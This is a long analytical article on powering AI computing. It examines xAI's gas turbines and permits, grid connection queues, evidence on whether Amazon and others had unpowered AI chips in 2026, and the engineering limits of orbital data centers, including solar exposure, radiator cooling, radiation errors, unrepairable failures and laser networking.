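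xAI moved quickly partly because it started without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site in spring 2025, when xAI had no permits for any of them. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The law center and the NAACP, a civil rights group, argued that federal law allows no such exemption. Gas turbines emit formaldehyde and smog-forming nitrogen oxides, and people nearby already lived with heavy industrial pollution. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

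xAI built the Mississippi plant for Colossus 2 in Southaven, just across the state line. Musk told Cheeky Pint that the team had to gang many turbines together and run high-voltage lines for a few miles, and he described the work as a series of "miracles". Mississippi let xAI run turbines as temporary units while the company sought a permit for permanent ones, and residents there objected to the noise and the fumes. Pandey and colleagues see the choice of a site on a state border as a new strategy, because it gives a developer two chances at a permit.

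In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of computing equipment, more than any other AI data center in operation. That is enough power to run about 540,000 GB300 chips. With Musk's margins, a site of that size would need about 1.6 GW of generation if it supplied all its own power. xAI has also ordered 1.9 GW of larger turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer that had only recently entered this market.

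Musk told the story to show how hard it is to power AI on Earth. But xAI did get a gigawatt online faster than the grid could have supplied it. It is less clear how many others can copy the method, since rental companies own a limited number of turbines and few sites are within a few miles of a more welcoming state.

### Ways round the wait

Other companies are already building their own plants. OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant in Texas in October 2025. Meta's site in Ohio uses five different types of turbine and engine, apparently because those were what it could get on time. Pandey and colleagues found 12 suppliers that had each won more than 400 MW of orders from US data centers by the end of 2025, or at least 4.8 GW in total. One supplier, Boom Supersonic, is developing a passenger jet and sold 1.2 GW of turbines derived from its engine.

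The table compares the options. The gas figures come from Pandey and colleagues. The solar figures are rough estimates based on typical US costs of $1 per watt for a solar farm and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries.

| Option | Size | Speed | Cost of 1 GW | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 5 to 60 MW each | 1 to 3 years, or weeks if rented | $1.5 to 2 billion | Factory queues, air permits |
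| Gas engines | 3 to 20 MW each | 15 to 24 months | $1.7 to 2 billion | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | About 2 GW a year from the main supplier | Weeks to install | More than turbines | Factory output |
| Solar with batteries | 4 GW of panels, 16 GWh of batteries | 1 to 2 years to build | About $7 billion | Land, permits, cloudy weeks |
| Cutting use at peak hours | Up to 76 GW across the US | As soon as a utility agrees | Low | Grid rules, local lines |
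| Less power for cooling | About 17% more chips per site | With each new building | Low | Hot weather |

Private gas power usually costs more than grid power, often much more. Companies pay for it because delay costs them even more. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $10 to 12 billion a year, so the purchase price of a small-turbine plant equals about two months of that revenue. But prices are rising, and turbines ordered from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those ordered in late 2025.

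Engines avoid the blade shortage but need a lot of maintenance. A 1 GW plant with a 25% margin needs 250 engines of 5 MW each. If each needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, the staff will carry out about three services a day.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They give off very little smog-forming pollution, which makes permits easier to get. The main supplier, Bloom Energy, said in 2025 that it would double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, enough for two very large sites. Pandey and colleagues expect small nuclear reactors and geothermal plants to add little before about 2029.

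A solar site needs 4 GW of panels to supply a steady 1 GW, according to Patel's ratio. The panels would cover about 90 square kilometers, and the site would also need batteries that can deliver 1 GW for roughly 16 hours. The $7 billion cost is well above that of a gas plant but less than a year of revenue from the computing, and the sunlight is free. The site would still need extra panels or backup gas generators for winter and cloudy weeks.

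Musk blamed tariffs of "several hundred percent" for keeping solar out of Colossus. Some exporters do face tariffs that high. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department set duties on panels and cells from four Southeast Asian countries, ranging from about 40% for one large producer in Malaysia to 375% for one in Thailand and more than 3,500% for some in Cambodia. Musk was also partly right to call American production "pitiful". In 2025 US factories could assemble more than 50 GW of panels a year but could make only a few gigawatts of the cells for them.

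The tariffs matter less to an AI company than Musk implied. He put Chinese cells at 25 to 30 cents per watt, but that is closer to what American buyers pay for finished panels. Chinese manufacturers sold finished panels abroad for about 10 cents per watt in 2025. At 4 GW, that price gap adds up to $600 million to $800 million, which a gigawatt of AI computing earns in less than a month. Land, permits and construction time better explain xAI's choice of gas.

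The largest of these options is to use the grid's spare capacity, which requires hardly any new power plants. Data centers could do this if they switched to batteries or slowed their work when demand peaks. Ostrovsky's figure of 76 GW is based on data centers cutting their grid use by the equivalent of only 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. If half of the world's AI chips are in the United States and their power needs keep growing at the recent rate, 76 GW would cover the growth from the end of 2025 until between mid-2028 and early 2029. Not all of this capacity would be where developers want to build, since local lines may be full even when the region has power to spare.

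Owners can also use less power for cooling. Cutting the peak cooling allowance from 40% to 20% would let the same supply run about 17% more chips. At sites with their own gas plants, the hot exhaust can drive the cooling system, which saves some electricity.

### Is the delay a policy choice?

Patel suggested that moving AI to space was "really a regulatory play", a way to avoid rules that slow building on land. Musk answered that space is easier to scale. When Patel suggested covering Nevada in solar panels, Musk said, "Try getting the permits for that." Musk thinks utilities move only as fast as the public commissions that oversee them. He answered "try doing it and then you'll see" when Patel said that turbine companies could make more turbines.

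The evidence on queues supports Patel. Grid operators generally take requests in order of arrival, so valuable projects wait behind doubtful ones, and Gillett notes that their rules give little credit to plants that offer to cover their own needs for short periods. Some regulators have changed that. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered new large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Pending requests at AEP Ohio soon fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. A Texas law from the same summer requires users of 75 MW or more to pay for their connection studies and disclose duplicate requests in the state. Those that connect in 2026 or later must also let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

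In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set national rules for connecting users that draw more than 20 MW, and proposed finishing connection studies within 60 days for those that agree to cut their use on request. In December the commission told PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to write rules for data centers located beside power plants.

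Permits are a policy choice too, as xAI found when Mississippi allowed what Tennessee had held up. But a fast permit can expose people who live downwind to more pollution, which Musk's account leaves out. Fuel cells, solar power and flexible use of the grid are better options than unpermitted turbines for a government that wants both speed and clean air.

Musk's argument is stronger on factories. No regulator can get a casting foundry or a transformer plant built in a year, and most of the announced expansions are due between 2027 and 2030. But money has sped up manufacturers more than he allowed for. GE Vernova raised its planned output by half in nine months, and Musk is betting with his own foundry that blade production can speed up. His orbital alternative also depends on factories. SpaceX aims to go from almost nothing to 100 GW of solar cells a year by 2030, while GE Vernova plans to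 add 10 GW of yearly output by then.

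## Did AI chips go unpowered by the end of 2026?

Some AI chips did go unpowered. By August 2026 Amazon was making room in warehouses for new racks of Nvidia chips because some of its data centers lacked the power to run them. It is much less clear whether a large share of the world's new chips went unpowered. Whether Musk was right depends on which of his two statements we test.

According to Patel's transcript, Musk said that towards the end of 2026 "chip production will probably outpace the ability to turn chips on", a claim about the whole industry. Shortly afterwards he guessed that owners of large clusters would "start getting to the point where they can't turn the chips on", and that chips would pile up. The guess would come true even if only a few companies couldn't power their chips at a few sites. Musk gave no quantity for either prediction.

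### The racks in Amazon's warehouses

The best evidence is an October Business Insider report on internal emails from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Sunil (2026) summarizes the report in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future". People familiar with the matter said some sites had space for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, so finished racks had to be stored in warehouses. According to one email, at least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting them into data centers.

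Amazon had also started taking racks, and paying for them, sooner under a new process called Early Rack Receipt. It used to take ownership of a rack only on delivery to a data center, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*. Amazon made the change because the supplier might otherwise sell scarce hardware to somebody else, according to SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026).

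An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice" and denied that the company as a whole had no plan for installing them. This doesn't contradict the emails, because Amazon can sensibly keep racks close to its sites and still have sites that can't take them.

The evidence does not fully support Sunil's headline, though. AWS expected to receive the $5 billion in August, and the reports do not give the amount still in storage at any later date. Individual racks may have spent anywhere from a week to several months in a warehouse.

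In early October the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, points out that this matches the $8 billion AWS expected to receive in August and September. But the newspaper's sources said that the chips in the sale were already installed, in more than ten data centers across five states. The sale looks like a way to raise cash and is little evidence of idle chips.

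### Microsoft and a larger estimate

Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of AI chips, had described the same problem before Musk predicted in February 2026 that it would spread. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's biggest problem was power, not a surplus of computing, and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He said Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling ready.

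One figure suggests a much larger number of unpowered chips. 龙 reports, without giving a source, that by April 2026 only about 5 GW of the 16 GW of US data centers due to start up that year was under construction. A very large data center takes about two years to build, so most of the rest could not have opened in time. If the United States gets half of the world's AI chips, its new chips would need 12 to 15 GW in 2026 on recent trends. That would leave 7 to 10 GW of chips without a data center to run in.

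A stockpile that large is hard to believe. The 5 GW figure leaves out space that companies finished earlier or freed by removing old servers. And 7 to 10 GW is more than all the world's new AI chips need in an average quarter. Companies with that much uninstalled hardware would have a strong reason to slow their orders, but so far they have increased them.

Company accounts don't settle the question either. Companies mostly book uninstalled chips as "construction in progress", along with half-built data centers. They also don't start depreciating chips until they put them to use, so a growing stock of unused chips would be hard to detect.

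### What rents and sales can show

Renting an AI chip became much more expensive during 2026. An index of on-demand prices for Nvidia's B200, the generation before the GB300, stood at $6.01 an hour in October, 40% above its January low of $4.29 and close to the record of $6.11 set in March. These high prices don't rule out the possibility that unused chips were piling up somewhere.

That doesn't follow, because the rent covers both a chip and a powered place to run it, and it rises when either is scarce. Chips in storage provide no computing, so a stockpile of them keeps rents high just as a chip shortage would. Growing demand raises the rent in both cases.

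Separate prices for chips and powered data center space would be more informative. If chips were scarce, powered halls would stand empty and unopened racks of chips would resell above list price. If power were scarce, powered halls would be expensive and owners would sell unopened racks at a discount.

In October Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, noted that even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, still rented for a good price. New chips do far more computing per watt, so an owner with GB300 racks in storage and A100s in operation should want to remove the A100s and give their power to the new chips. The continued use of A100s therefore suggests that most owners do not have new chips sitting without power. This is weak evidence, because GB300 racks need liquid cooling, which many older data halls lack, and because customers may have long contracts for the old machines.

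Nvidia's sales, like rents, are ambiguous evidence of whether chips went unpowered. The company reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 110% in a year. Nvidia earns that money whether or not its customers plug the chips in, and unpowered chips would pile up only if sales were strong.

Nvidia's plans for later years are better evidence. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Nvidia's outlook for the current quarter assumes no sales of data center chips to China, the country Musk exempted, so its recent forecasts mostly concern the buyers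 he had in mind.

Those buyers can cut orders quickly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an October podcast that the company commits to buildings two years ahead but buys servers only a few months ahead, and can stop buying them if it doesn't need them (凤凰网, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, 2026). If unusable racks were accumulating everywhere, orders should be falling by now. The argument is weaker for Amazon itself, since Early Rack Receipt is meant for buying racks before there is somewhere to put them.

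There is also direct evidence that components stayed scarce. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that higher prices for memory and other parts added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, which reached $220 billion. Musk had told Patel that memory was his biggest worry about chip supply. He expected power to be the limit first and chips later, but in 2026 companies were short of both.

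Companies switched on a lot of computing capacity during the year, though the total is hard to establish. Colossus 2 alone had reached 946 MW by September. AWS's second-quarter sales were 37% higher than a year earlier, and cloud companies earn their money from running machines. Still, Jassy said in October that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and much of it for 2028.

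### How big the pile could be

Amazon's emails allow a rough upper limit on how much hardware it had in storage. Deliveries of $5 billion in August and $3 billion in each of the next two months add up to $11 billion, over almost the same period as Nvidia's latest quarter. If Amazon had installed none of those racks by the end of October, it would have been storing the equivalent of 10% of Nvidia's data center sales for the quarter. The true share must be lower, because Amazon surely installed some of the racks and the price of a finished rack includes parts that Nvidia doesn't make.

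Converting dollars into megawatts requires a price per rack. Nvidia does not publish one, so the table assumes $4 million. It also uses a peak draw of 120.8 kilowatts per rack, from *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a blog post by Introl, a company that installs such equipment.

| Part of the $11 billion still in storage | Value | Racks | Computing power | Compared with Nvidia's data center sales |
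|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $2.75 billion | about 690 | 83 MW | 2.6% |
| Half | $5.5 billion | about 1,400 | 166 MW | 5% |
| All | $11 billion | about 2,750 | 332 MW | 10% |

At $3 million per rack, the rack and megawatt figures would be a third higher. The percentages would not change, because they are ratios of dollar amounts.

With Musk's allowances for cooling and spare generators, each rack needs about 218 kilowatts of generation, so Amazon's full $11 billion of racks would need 600 MW. On recent trends, the world's AI chips need an extra 24 to 30 GW in 2026, an average of 6 to 7.5 GW a quarter. Amazon's racks would account for 8 to 10% of that quarterly increase, again assuming every one of them was idle. The 600 MW is also about 4% of the 13.9 GW of data centers that Amazon already operates in the United States, according to the research firm Cleanview.

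This limit covers only Amazon, which operates more capacity than any of its rivals (69% more than Microsoft) and may not be typical. The emails don't show whether other large buyers were storing racks on the same scale. If they were, the worldwide share could well exceed 10%.

### Waiting for power, a building or a truck

Musk blamed a shortage of electricity, and the sites in Business Insider's report fit that explanation because they had floor space but no power. They may have lacked a transformer or a substation rather than a power plant, but Musk's complaint also covered electrical equipment, so it seems fair to count such cases in his favor.

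Other delays have little to do with electricity supply. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AI infrastructure at AWS, told a staff meeting in September that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon was paying to house them for the two or three years until a project was finished. TechSpot describes the stored racks as waiting for the final site to be completed, which suggests construction delays as much as a lack of power. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, said more generally that permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and chips progress at different speeds and are rarely ready at the same time.

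Construction delays can even cause power shortages. AWS keeps an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks supply that utilities have promised but that Amazon might not get. The risks include crowded transmission lines, demands to cut consumption, and clauses under which Amazon loses its place on the grid if a project misses a deadline. A rack left idle by such a loss lacks electricity because construction was late.

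A full warehouse is weak evidence of a power crisis, because storing some chips would make sense even if every site were on schedule. At the October index price, renting out the 72 chips in a rack would bring in about $315,000 a month. Storing a $4 million rack for three months costs about $260,000, made up of $60,000 in interest at 6% a year and $200,000 for a twentieth of its five-year working life. That is less than one month's lost rent, before running costs are deducted, so a company that fears getting its chips a month or two late may reasonably buy them a quarter early. The calculation somewhat overstates Amazon's case for storing chips, because large customers pay less than the on-demand price.

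### Was Musk right?

On the narrower reading, AI chips did go unpowered by the end of 2026. By the second half of the year, at least one owner of very large clusters had chips that some of its sites could not power, which is what Musk guessed would start to happen. He deserves only modest credit for the timing, given what Nadella had said three months before the interview.

The broader claim, that the industry as a whole makes more chips than it can turn on, remains unproven in early December and looks more likely wrong than right. Racks waiting specifically for electricity probably amount to a few percent of a quarter's deliveries, but that is a guess based mainly on one company, and a figure above 10% would not be shocking. The situation could also get worse soon after the deadline. Kalyanaraman promised Jassy in 2023 that AWS would be out of its capacity shortage before 2027, but Amazon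 now expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 as well.

The largest buyers could settle the question by disclosing how many racks each received in a quarter, how many it switched on, and why any rack waited more than about 90 days. Amazon must have most of this information already, since it tracks its early deliveries and its power at risk. Without these disclosures, the next best test would be the resale price of unopened GB300 racks. A steep discount while rents are near their record would be strong evidence that Musk was right about the whole industry.

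## Can AI chips be powered, cooled and kept running in orbit?

The racks in Amazon's warehouses were short of electricity, and a satellite in the right orbit has plenty. But the satellite has to shed heat without air or water, withstand radiation that corrupts calculations, run without technicians, and use lasers where a data center uses cables. Engineers have done most of this on a small scale, but nobody has yet combined it all in a computing satellite that draws 100 kilowatts.

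### Sunlight and shadow

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. At ground level it delivers about 1,000 at best, the level at which manufacturers rate their panels. A panel rated at 1 kilowatt would produce about 1.36 kilowatts in orbit, around the clock. On the ground, with the 25% capacity factor that Patel used, it averages 0.25 kilowatts. The ratio is 5.4, so Musk's "about five times" is correct for a sunny desert site. With the 16% average capacity factor for all US solar panels, the ratio would be 8.5. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's orbital computing project Suncatcher, gives a similar figure of up to eight times for a panel at middle latitudes.

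Panels in orbit also wear out, mainly because of radiation and repeated heating and cooling. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that panels produce 75 to 95% of their original output at the end of their lives. A satellite that still needs full power in its last year must launch with 5 to 33% more panel than it needs on its first day. If output falls steadily to 85%, the average advantage over a desert site drops from 5.4 times to about 5 times.

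Whether a satellite gets constant sunlight depends on its orbit. A satellite 550 kilometers up can spend as much as 37% of each orbit in Earth's shadow. The usual remedy is a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit, and at the right tilt the plane turns once a year, so it keeps facing the Sun.

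Even there it is not quite "always sunny in space", as Musk put it. Earth's axis is tilted, so around one solstice the Sun moves far enough out of line for low satellites to dip into the shadow. According to the standard formula that Turyshev uses, a circular orbit of radius r avoids the shadow when sin β ≥ R/r, where R is Earth's radius and β is the angle between the Sun and the plane of the orbit. For dawn-dusk orbits, the formula gives these worst cases:

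| Altitude | Longest time in shadow | Length of one orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 650 km (Google's example) | 20 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 13 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 1,400 to 2,000 km | None | 114 to 127 minutes |

At 650 kilometers, the shadow season lasts about three months a year. Running 120 kilowatts of chips through 20 minutes of darkness takes 40 kilowatt-hours. Storing that would require about 500 kilograms of batteries, assuming values near the middle of Turyshev's ranges for battery weight, depth of discharge and ageing. At Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton, the whole satellite could weigh only 1.2 tons. It would make more sense to let the chips idle, losing about 4% of the year's computing, and send their work to satellites still in sunlight. So Musk was right that an orbital data center can do without large batteries, as long as its software can handle the interruptions.

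Musk also told Cheeky Pint that the orbit need not be polar, because "if you just go high enough, you start getting out of Earth's shadow". That is true, but only at very high altitudes. At 2,000 kilometers, a satellite whose orbital plane lines up with the Sun still spends 28% of its time in the dark. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, the shadow falls only around the equinoxes, for up to 70 minutes a day. A rocket can carry much less to that height, and the satellite would have to cross Earth's radiation belts. The dawn-dusk band looks like the better choice, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think it has room for terawatts of computing.

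### Cooling in a vacuum

A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. On Earth, air or water touches the hot parts and carries the heat away. A vacuum contains almost nothing that could do this, which is why a thermos flask keeps coffee hot, so a satellite can only lose heat by giving off infrared light. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate:

P = ε σ A T⁴

Here P is the power radiated in watts, A is the surface's area in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

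At 330 K (57°C), a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off 605 watts per square meter of surface, or 1,210 watts per square meter of panel if it radiates from both sides. A satellite that uses 120 kilowatts, like SpaceX's AI1, would need 99 square meters of this two-sided panel, or a square about 10 meters on a side. Raising the radiator's temperature by 20%, to 396 K, multiplies its output by 1.2⁴, or 2.07, and cuts the panel to 48 square meters. This confirms Musk's claim that a 20% increase halves the radiator's mass, if mass is proportional to area.

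A real radiator has to be larger, because it also absorbs heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite. If it absorbs a fifth as much heat as it gives off, it needs 25% more area, and if it absorbs two-fifths, it needs 67% more. Keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun avoids most of the sunlight, and this is easy in a dawn-dusk orbit. Turyshev estimates that a megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface. Scaled down to 120 kilowatts, that is 150 square meters of two-sided panel, about 50% more than in the ideal case.

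A pumped liquid usually carries the heat from the chips to the panel, and a small meteoroid or piece of debris can puncture the pipes. Turyshev gives the chance of no punctures as e^(−φAT), where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the area and T is the number of years. If φ were one per 1,000 square meters per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 150-square-meter radiator would have a 47% chance of lasting five years without a puncture, and a 2,500-square-meter one would have practically none. Builders therefore have to divide large radiators into sections that they can shut off separately, and the extra valves and pipes add weight.

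Cooling chips in orbit requires no new physics. The International Space Station can shed about 70 kilowatts of heat through loops of ammonia. But astronauts had to replace faulty pump units on spacewalks in 2010 and 2013, and a computing satellite would have no astronauts to make such repairs.

Heat already limits computing on small satellites. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, report that heat and available energy capped the usable computing power of BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite with ordinary commercial processors. In another of their orbital tests, overheating interrupted a model during a long task, so the software had to save its progress and resume later. Neither satellite was a purpose-built data center, and larger radiators would have helped, but a chip's rated speed on the ground is still a poor guide to how long it can sustain that speed in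 orbit.

### Why not run the chips hotter?

Musk's halving looks less useful because it needs a radiator at 396 K (123°C). The chip is always hotter than the radiator, since heat flows from the chip to the radiator, and Nvidia requires its chips to stay below 105°C, according to Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. In a January X post quoted by van Berkel, Musk wrote that AI chips are designed to operate at 370 K (97°C), but that can only be the chip's temperature, not the radiator's. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that 60°C is about the hottest coolant a liquid-cooled chip can take without slowing down, so the 57°C in the example above is already close to the limit.

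Hotter chips are also less efficient, because more current leaks through their transistors and they need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from the published operating conditions of Nvidia's Rubin chip to estimate how temperature affects clock speed and the energy needed per token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step). The last column combines their energy figures with the Stefan-Boltzmann law.

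| Coolant temperature | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 joules | 100% |
| 60°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 joules | 107% |
| 85°C (chip slowed to stay at 105°C) | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 joules | 94% |

On these estimates, running today's chips hotter saves almost no radiator. Each square meter of radiator sheds more heat, but the chips produce more heat for the same work and need more solar panels. Only the 45°C row is close to measured data, so the exact percentages could easily be wrong. Still, the saving Musk described depends on a chip that stays efficient when hot, which he told Patel he wanted to design. On 1 December, Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin platform redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*), but it has yet to fly.

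Heat also shortens a chip's life. Engineers often model this with the Arrhenius equation, in which ageing speeds up exponentially with temperature. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value for silicon chips, a chip at 105°C ages about 3.3 times as fast as one at 85°C. Some causes of failure depend less on heat, so total failures would probably rise by less than that. The extra failures would be permanent in orbit, where there would be no technician to replace the chips as there would be on Earth.

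### What radiation does to the chips

Radiation degrades chips as the dose adds up, and a single particle can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, which may spoil a calculation or crash the computer. Manufacturers can harden chips against both, but van Berkel notes that hardened chips are slower, expensive and several generations behind. Orbital data centers will therefore have to use more or less ordinary chips.

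Google tested Trillium, one of its tensor processing units (TPUs) for AI, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran memory tests, heavy calculations and a language-model workload while the protons hit it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb a radiation dose of 150 rad a year in Google's chosen orbit, or 750 rad in five years. The chip's main memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose.

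Single hits were more of a problem. The last column of the table is Google's estimate of 150 rad a year divided by the dose at which each kind of error occurred.

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected error in the AI chip's output | About 17 rad | 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 3 to 4 a year per chip |
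| Crash of the host computer | 400 rad (memory), 450 rad (processor) | One every 17 months per host |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | One every 33 years per chip |

Musk told Patel that such errors hardly matter, because a model with trillions of parameters can absorb a few flipped bits. This is usually true of the parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, although many models store them in a 16-bit format in which one unlucky flip can turn 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. But the parameters sit in the main memory, which is better protected because it has its own error correction. Google found that the undetected errors came mostly from the circuits that do the calculations and the small memory beside them, which Musk's argument doesn't address.

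Errors caused by radiation can be hard to notice. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) fired protons at a small processor running an image-recognition network. It sometimes produced corrupted output while the program kept running and the system log, a memory test and power readings showed nothing wrong. The chip was much simpler than a TPU, so its error rates can't be applied to TPUs.

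Musk's conclusion still holds for answering queries. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that about one query in 3 million would return a wrong result, if each takes a chip one second. A job that runs for an hour on one chip has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an undetected error, which is tolerable for a chatbot but less so for an agent that handles payments.

Training is different because thousands of chips repeatedly combine their results, and one bad number can spread to all of them. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the rates in Google's test, 16,384 TPUs in orbit would hit an uncorrectable memory error every nine minutes and an undetected error every four. Training might still work at those rates with better safeguards. Google's supercomputers on the ground already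 use built-in self-tests and hardware replay, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Google Details Five Generations of TPU Training Supercomputers*. But the Suncatcher paper leaves the effect of radiation on training for further study.

A proton beam also doesn't reproduce the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays, which are rarer but can do more damage in a single hit. Google is now testing the chips in orbit on a prototype satellite with four TPUs, built with the satellite company Planet and launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). If the beam test was accurate, the four chips together should produce about three undetected errors a month.

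The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* describes the main aim as testing whether such a chip can run reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling. A month later the chip was running Gemma, an open model from Google, according to OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’*. Starcloud says the satellite also trained nanoGPT, a very small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

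Starcloud showed that an ordinary data center chip can survive launch and do useful work in orbit, which had been uncertain. Its satellite is much weaker evidence of reliability, because even if such chips failed at a rate of 10% a year, a single one would have a 90% chance of surviving its first year. Cooling an H100, which draws at most about 700 watts, is also far easier than cooling a 120-kilowatt rack.

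### Failures that nobody can repair

Patel asked how Musk would service chips that fail, "which happens quite often in training". Musk answered that most failures are "infant mortality", meaning faults that appear soon after a chip is switched on. He said SpaceX could run the chips on the ground first and launch only those that survive, which are "quite reliable" from then on.

Nearly 60% of the unexpected interruptions Meta recorded came from the AI chips or their memory, which works out to roughly one fault per ten chips per year. Many of these faults clear after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure must be lower. Meta's totals don't separate new chips from older ones, so it's unclear how many faults a trial run on the ground would have caught.

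The chip failure rate matters a lot over a five-year mission. If 1% of the chips fail permanently each year, 95% still work at the end. At 3% a year, 86% do, and at 10%, only 59%. The first two rates are manageable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare chips the simplest solution, and a satellite could also keep running with fewer working chips. At 10%, the owner would lose about a fifth of the satellite's total output over the five years, not counting other failures.

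Ground tests can't catch everything. According to Rojas, the launch that follows them subjects the satellite to about ten minutes of intense vibration and acceleration of up to ten times the force of gravity. Engineers routinely shake satellites on the ground to imitate this, but years of radiation and thousands of passes through Earth's shadow are harder to imitate. A whole rack also depends on shared parts such as pumps, power converters and network switches. On Earth, a technician can replace a failed switch in an hour, but in orbit a failed switch could disable all 72 chips unless the builder has installed a backup.

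If one satellite failed in a constellation of 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, all its chips would be lost, but the fleet would lose only 0.01% of its capacity. Musk's claim that servicing is not an issue therefore seems plausible for a large fleet that answers queries, provided that no more than a few percent of the capacity fails permanently each year. He gave no figure for the permanent failure rate, though xAI must have one for its own clusters.

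### Lasers instead of cables

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites already exchange data by laser, at about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers. Although that is fast for a satellite, it is slow for an AI cluster. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a building, each with 72 links of 800 gigabits per second, to 8,000 satellites, each with laser links to four or six neighbors.

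The difference matters most in training. The machines each work on their own share of the text, then pool their results to update the model before going on to the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, van Berkel's assumptions imply that about 12 terabytes must cross from one half of the cluster to the other at each update. The calculations between updates take about 3 milliseconds. Dividing the 12 terabytes by each network's capacity gives the time for the exchange:

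| Network | Capacity between halves | Time to exchange 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Cables on the ground | 28,800 terabytes per second | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Satellites in a cube, Starlink's lasers | 10 terabytes per second | 1.2 seconds |
| Satellites in a flat sheet, Starlink's lasers | 2.25 terabytes per second | 5.3 seconds |
| Satellites in a cube, lasers 100 times faster | 1,000 terabytes per second | 12 milliseconds |

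With Starlink's lasers, the satellites would spend more than 99% of their time waiting for data. Van Berkel concludes that training the largest models in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground, and that expecting it to become competitive even within ten years looks optimistic.

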